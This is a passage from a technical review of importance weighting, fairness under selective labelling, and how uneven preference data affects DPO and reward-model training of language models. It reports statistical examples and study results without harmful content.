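Contexts can also become steadily rarer in the training data without disappearing. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in training and $\delta$ in the target population. The importance weight is $e^{\delta x-\delta^2/2}$, which, for $\delta>0$, grows without limit as $x$ increases. In large samples, the effective sample size is a fraction $e^{-\delta^2}$ of the number of records. This fraction is 37% for a shift of one standard deviation and 1.8% for two. For three it is about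 0.01%, so 10,000 records give an effective sample size of only about one.

Much of the theory of weighting assumes that the weights have an upper limit or that the analyst knows them exactly. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, analyse weights that are both unlimited and unknown. They first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the target population with a mixture of the training and target populations. In an equal mixture, a context with importance weight $w$ has a relative ratio of

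$$\phi=\frac{2w}{w+1},$$

which never exceeds 2 and is therefore easier to estimate. They then cap the estimate just below 2 and convert it back with $w=\phi/(2-\phi)$. The cap can rise as the analyst collects more contexts.

The largest weights remain hard to estimate. A weight of 99 corresponds to a relative ratio of 1.98, but if the ratio is estimated as 1.97, the converted weight is about 66. At a relative ratio of 1, the same 0.01 error changes the weight by only 2%.

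Liu and colleagues prove that regression with these weights learns at close to the best possible rate if the true function is smooth enough and the analyst has many contexts from both populations. These contexts do not need outcomes, so they may be cheap to collect. The proof also requires the weights, raised to a power slightly above two, to have a finite average. The proof covers the normal example, although a large shift would still require an enormous sample.

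### When the same record means different things

Weighting also fails if people with identical records respond differently to treatment for a reason missing from the records. In the two-group example, where treatment changes the outcome by −1 in group A and +2 in group B, suppose nobody recorded each person's group. Everyone's record is then identical, so every importance weight is 1. The estimated average effect stays at −0.7 and nobody gets treatment, although B's share of the population has risen from 10% to 50%.

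If the data record group membership, the analyst can give the scarce group, B, more weight. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, simulated this with 5,000 training records from two groups and models that did not use group membership as a feature. When the features predicted the outcome in the same way in both groups, upweighting the scarce group only added noise. When the relationship differed between groups, upweighting improved the ranking of people by risk within the scarce group. These results match the theory for correct and misspecified models, respectively.

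### When an earlier decision determines whose outcome is known

Lenders see repayment only on the loans they grant, and police find out whether someone is carrying a weapon only if they search that person. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that a policy can look fair on records limited to such cases and still be unfair to the wider population.

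Suppose half of the creditworthy applicants in each of two groups have a long credit history and half have a short one. Past lenders treated both kinds of applicant alike in the favoured group. In the other group, they approved mostly applicants with long histories, who make up 90% of that group's creditworthy borrowers on record. A designer wants creditworthy people in both groups to have the same chance of approval. In the recorded data, approving everyone with a long history and no one else gives creditworthy people in the disfavoured group a 90% approval rate. Matching that rate in the favoured group requires also approving four-fifths of those with short histories. Among all applicants, however, these rules approve 90% of creditworthy people in the favoured group and 50% in the other.

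Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern in data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and sometimes searched people in the street. They trained a logistic regression on people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, to predict whether a search would find one. They adjusted the search policy in two ways. "Equal opportunity" gives innocent people of every race the same chance of being targeted. "Equalized odds" also equalises the share of weapon carriers whom the policy misses. To estimate the effects across the whole city, they weighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct.

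| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, among people stopped | 11% | 14% |
| White, citywide | 11% | 15% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% |

Weighting helps here by exposing the gap, and a designer can use the same weights to choose fairer thresholds. In a simulated loan example where the true answer was known, weighting reduced the excess harshness towards the disadvantaged group. But the citywide figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that, within each race and precinct, the people stopped resembled everyone else in their other recorded features. The second is that people with the same recorded features were equally likely to carry a weapon whether or not police stopped them. Nobody can check either assumption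 without data on people the police did not stop.

Weights can also add to the harm if the analyst misjudges which outcomes are missing. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) examines a common method that removes the association between group and outcome from the weighted data, without aiming to match a target population. In one simulation, a minority made up 20% of the data and 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. The method gives each minority member with the condition a weight of about 0.79, so the model learns to underestimate the minority's risk. The share of minority cases the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members, while overall accuracy barely changed.

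The simulated records were accurate. In real data on postpartum depression, a minority group may appear to have fewer cases because doctors screen its members less often. The method would then give the group's recorded cases more weight, which Ionescu and colleagues think might partly correct the error. The records alone do not show whether a low rate reflects good health or too little screening.

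Test results can be selective in the same way. In the hospital data in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026), 46% of patients who died or needed intensive care had a chest X-ray result within three hours, compared with 22% of other patients. A model trained only on patients with X-rays would therefore learn from unusually sick patients.

### Collecting more data or upweighting what exists

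When a group has few records, a designer can give them more weight or collect more. In the two-group example with 1,000 records, counting each of the 100 records from B five times leaves the standard error of B's separate estimate at 1.0. Collecting 500 records from each group instead would reduce it to 0.45. A single-effect model fitted to the balanced records would also estimate the target average of +0.5 with a standard error of 0.32, compared with 0.53 after weighting.

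In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) used five datasets, including skin images, book reviews and online-course records, to compare upweighting a group's records with changing the mix of records. They varied each group's share while holding the total number of records fixed. Upweighting helped most when a group had very few records, but it helped less than a better mix of records. It had little effect on the course and income data and made predictions worse on the book reviews.

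Rolf and colleagues also modelled how a group's error falls as its own records and the total number of records increase. If the error from a group's own records is inversely proportional to their number, and the groups are equally hard to learn, the best sample for the whole population contains 25% from a group that makes up 10% of it, because the first additional records from a scarce group reduce error more than further records from a common one. But they simulated collection by drawing from existing datasets, so the additional records always came from the same source as the test data, which is often not the case in real collection.

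No known study of a deployed or clinical decision system tests both new data and upweighting, and recent hospital studies each test one of them. Kumar and Rose tested whether upweighting, copying records and generating synthetic patients improved predictions of death among people in hospital with heart failure. They trained models on records from Boston and from Stanford, and tested them on 37,008 later Stanford admissions. None of the methods consistently improved the ranking of patients by risk within racial and ethnic groups, and some made it worse. Upweighting and copying raised the share of deaths detected in some groups by up to 15 percentage points, but only with one type of model and one way of setting the threshold.

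The smallest group shows why the gains were unreliable. The earlier Stanford data contained 79 admissions of American Indian or Alaska Native patients, of which about 3%, or about two, ended in death. To give this group the same total weight as white patients, each of its admissions has to count about 166 times as much as a white patient's, so the model's risk estimates for the group depend largely on those two deaths.

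Adding new data can also lower accuracy. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 from another. For Black patients, the best added hospital raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Neither the number nor the share of Black patients in the added data reliably predicted the benefit. Added data helped more when it brought the model's average prediction for a group closer to the group's actual outcome rate.

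Some of this variation is probably noise. Each test used 400 patients, and at one hospital only 42 of 2,529 patients were Black, so a typical test set there would include about seven Black patients. The results still suggest that data from another hospital are a poor substitute for more data from the population the policy will serve. Even more data from the same hospital did not help every group.

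Whether a model needs training data from a group depends on how differently the model represents that group's cases. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) retrained image and text models while varying each group's share of the data from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the retraining data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining data included none from that source. Group shares affected accuracy more when the model's internal features separated the groups more clearly.

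For two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, while balancing by type of scan or viewing angle raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. Designers could therefore measure this separation before deciding which data to collect. However, the initial training had usually included every group, so a group missing from the retraining data was not new to the model. Alloula and colleagues also warn that coarse categories can hide a need for data. A model may be insensitive to the overall share of non-white patients and still need more records from a particular ethnic group.

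## Language models trained on unevenly collected preferences

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons, in which a human rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt is the context, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. The data can be uneven in three ways. Some kinds of prompt may be rare, raters may have compared some pairs of responses far more often than others, and some groups of people may have supplied most of the judgements.

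### Reward models and direct preference optimization

The usual theory assumes that response $y$ to prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it beats another response $y'$ with probability

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac1{1+e^{-z}},$$

so a response with a reward advantage of 1 wins about 73% of the time.

In two-stage training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons. They then adjust the language model to maximise

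$$\mathbb E\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. If the policy can take any form, the best one for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The reward therefore equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in a comparison between two responses. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss:

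$$-\sum_i\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^{w}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{w}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^{l}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{l}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

Here $y_i^w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_i^l$ the one the rater rejected. DPO is simpler than two-stage training and uses less compute, but any limit on the policy also limits the rewards DPO can fit.

### How comparison counts can reverse a ranking

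Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the policy class can express. The projection minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{x,y,y'}\,\|\,p_{x,y,y'}\big),$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between two responses, $p^*$ is the true probability that the first one wins, and $p$ is the probability the policy implies. If the policy class can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter in the limit. If it cannot, the counts decide which comparisons the policy gets wrong, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors.

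Their example has a single prompt and three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $(e^\theta,e^{-\theta},1)$. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely and the expected reward is 1.00. It can represent only rewards of the form $\beta(\theta,-\theta,0)$, so raising the reward for response 1 lowers the reward for response 2 by the same amount.

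Suppose $\beta=2$ and nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 has a true advantage of 1, so DPO sets $2\theta=1$, or $\theta=0.5$. This value of $\theta$ also makes response 2, the best one, less likely, even though raters hardly ever compared it with anything. The table shows the result with unlimited data for different mixes of comparisons.

| Comparisons | $\theta$ | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
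|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| Almost only 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 19% | 0.88 |
| All pairs equally | −0.21 | 41% | 1.08 |
| Almost only 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 42% | 1.09 |
| Almost only 2 and 3 | −1.00 | 67% | 1.42 |

The last row has the highest reward, but its policy has moved further from its starting point than the penalty in the two-stage objective justifies. If raters compare responses 1 and 2 as often as responses 2 and 3, DPO ranks response 1 above response 2 once they compare responses 1 and 3 more than about 3.65 times as often as either of those pairs.

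As in Qian and Murphy's example, the problem comes from the reward fit and not the policy class, since a policy with a very negative $\theta$ would pick response 2 nearly every time. Weighting each comparison by the inverse of its pair's count would restore the policy in the equal-count row, provided that raters had compared every pair at least sometimes.

Two-stage training with a reward model that can express the true rewards would reach a $\theta$ of about −0.33 and an expected reward of 1.13, regardless of the counts. Gopalan and colleagues assume such a reward model when they compare the two methods. A misspecified reward model would have its own projection, which would also depend on the counts.

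### What AuxDPO adds

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which gives each training response an adjustable offset $\delta$ and adds it to the reward in the DPO loss. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. They must satisfy

$$\sum_{x,y}\rho(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=0,$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the frequency of prompt $x$ and the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. This prevents the offsets from absorbing differences in reward that should change the policy. In the example the gradients for the three responses are 1, −1 and 0, so responses 1 and 2 must have equal offsets. An exact fit is then possible:

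$$\beta(\theta,-\theta,0)+(c,c,0)=(1,2,0)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta=-\frac1{2\beta},\quad c=\frac32.$$

This solution fits every pair exactly, so the counts no longer affect it. With $\beta=2$, $\theta$ is −0.25 instead of the −0.33 from two-stage training, because the constraint uses an approximation that is accurate only for large $\beta$.

The researchers also ran the example with finite counts, and their results match $\beta=1$. With 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3 and five for each other pair, DPO reduced the expected reward to 0.895, while AuxDPO raised it to 1.199. With ten comparisons per pair, DPO reached 1.17 and AuxDPO reached 1.20.

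They then trained language models on UltraFeedback, a large general-purpose preference dataset, and tested them on other benchmarks. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. DPO raised this to 27.1% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, the model scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model prefers the better response, training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by 8% relative to its starting point, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

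### Whether large models are flexible enough

The example may not carry over to language models, because its policy has only one parameter. With two free parameters, the policy could express the true rewards exactly, and at $\beta=2$ it would reach an expected reward of 1.32 under any counts that link all three responses. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion parameters, and UltraFeedback has about 340,000 comparisons, so the model may be able to fit every comparison in its training data.

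Gopalan and colleagues reply, correctly, that there are far more possible prompts and responses than parameters, so no real model can express every reward function. But the reward function that people actually have may be much simpler than an arbitrary one. Their experiments give more direct evidence. AuxDPO beat DPO by a wide margin when only the last layer or a small add-on was trainable, as misspecification would produce. AuxDPO also beat DPO when all the parameters were trainable, which suggests that large models still have the problem.

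However, the theory may not explain the gains in large models. When a model has more parameters than there are offsets and the gradients for the training responses are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly on the training data, which would make AuxDPO identical to DPO. For large models, the researchers replace the constraint with a penalty and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The offsets could therefore help in some other way, such as by absorbing labelling errors. The language-model tests also did not vary how often raters compared each pair, so they do not measure how much uneven counts harm a large model.

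### Better responses and misleading cues

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analyse a policy that can take any form. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws for each prompt, with distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, DPO produces

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a response that is 10% more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones becomes about 2.6 times as likely, relative to one that is equally common in both. In experiments, using better chosen responses consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Developers might therefore gain more from adding good responses than from balancing comparisons among mediocre ones.

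Pan and colleagues also conclude that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the comparisons. If the policy is restricted, training can lower that probability. In the three-response example, training only on comparisons between responses 1 and 3 cut the probability of response 2 from 33% to 19%.

Comparisons can also teach a model to rely on cues that merely accompany quality, such as length. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theoretical result that DPO can keep relying on such cues even with unlimited data from the same source. This happens if longer responses win more often, or if length is correlated with the features that raters value. A correctly specified model trained to its optimum would give length no weight once those features were included. Lasting reliance on length therefore suggests that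 the policy cannot express how those features determine the raters' choices, or that training stopped early.

Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a cue such as length, with the winner picked at random. A tie changes the model only if the model rates one response above the other. The strength of the correction is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the difference between the responses' implied rewards, so it is zero at $m=0$ and 76% of its maximum at $m=2$. They therefore select the ties with the largest differences. In simple models and in language models, this selection reduced reliance on the cues about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties. If the longer response is always the better one in the original data, no reweighting can separate length from quality, but ties add pairs that differ in length and not in quality.

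The way developers generate responses can also introduce cues. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares preference data from a single pair of models with data from a larger pool, and attributes the single pair's poor results to signals that identify which model wrote a response. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that DPO made a recommendation model suggest popular items even more and obscure ones even less. They added a penalty for behaving differently across groups of similar cases, which improved performance by an average of 17% under four kinds of shift.

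### Weighting comparisons toward the prompts that matter

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, tested weighting on reward models. Their method calculates how a small change in each comparison's weight would affect the trained model's error on a target set, adjusts the weights, and repeats. They trained on about 156,000 comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The target set was 6,796 comparisons about science, mathematics and coding.

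On 6,796 further comparisons of the same kind, the weights reduced the average loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Random guessing would give 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned little useful for these prompts. The learned weights can also discount unreliable labels, so they are not pure importance weights. Learning them requires labelled comparisons from the target population.

Weights learned on a model with half a billion parameters also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. These larger models trained for only one pass through the data, whereas in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, weights lost their effect over many passes. A weight can also fall to zero, which removes its comparison altogether.

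Collecting data from the target population also helped. Driss and colleagues tested three ways to use a limited number of target comparisons. Training on most of them and keeping 250 to learn the weights worked better than using all of them for either purpose, at every number of comparisons they tried.

Learned weights can favor a scarce kind of prompt without being explicitly designed to target it. *JURIST* (2026) trains small models to judge computer code. Hard problems make up 23.0% of its training data but 46.6% of its test data, and the learned weights shifted toward these under-represented problems.

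In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) obtained much smaller gains from a robust weighting method that does not require knowing the target mix. They divided comparisons into six groups of similar text, changed the group proportions between training and testing, and gave more weight in training to groups with high losses. For a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points over DPO and worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points and worst-group accuracy did not improve.

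Training the Qwen model on slightly altered prompts, without group weights, raised its worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points. Combining altered prompts, group weights and protection against wrong labels raised it by 5.5 points. In this test, making the model less sensitive to small changes in the prompt helped the worst group more than weighting did.

### Weighting raters toward the public

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) balances raters instead of prompts. It compares three ways of training Llama models with DPO on PRISM, a dataset that records its raters' demographics. The first uses all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters without weights. The second weights each rater by the probability of being selected for a panel that matches the US population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. The third uses only the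 5,737 comparisons from one such panel of 145 raters.

Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers to 3,000 questions against principles that a broadly representative group of Americans had written and voted on. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the version with weighted raters beat the unweighted version 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The version trained on the panel beat the unweighted version 61.8% of the time, despite using a tenth of the data.

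Representativeness alone cannot easily explain the panel's larger advantage. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all panels that could have been drawn, so both methods target the same mix of raters. But the panel's model was trained on each comparison about 20 times, while the other two models were trained on each about twice. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers shortened the panel's training. However, they drew only one panel, and none of the main comparisons used a random panel of the same size. Both balanced versions also gave prolific raters less influence, so even the two-point gain from weighting may not come entirely from balancing demographics.

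The gain from weighting grew with the size of the model. On a score based on the judge's rankings, the gap between the weighted and unweighted versions was 0.038 at one billion parameters, 0.045 at three billion and 0.076 at eight billion. This suggests that larger models do not make weighting unnecessary.

Even a flexible model cannot resolve disagreements between raters when its only input is the prompt. Suppose one group prefers the shorter of two answers 70% of the time and another prefers it 20% of the time. The shorter answer wins 65% of comparisons if the first group supplies 90% of them, but 45% if both groups count equally. A perfectly flexible model would reproduce whichever figure the groups' weights imply, so here the weights determine whose preferences it follows. A model that also received the rater's group could learn both preferences without weights, but its developer would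 have to decide which one to apply to a user whose group is unknown.
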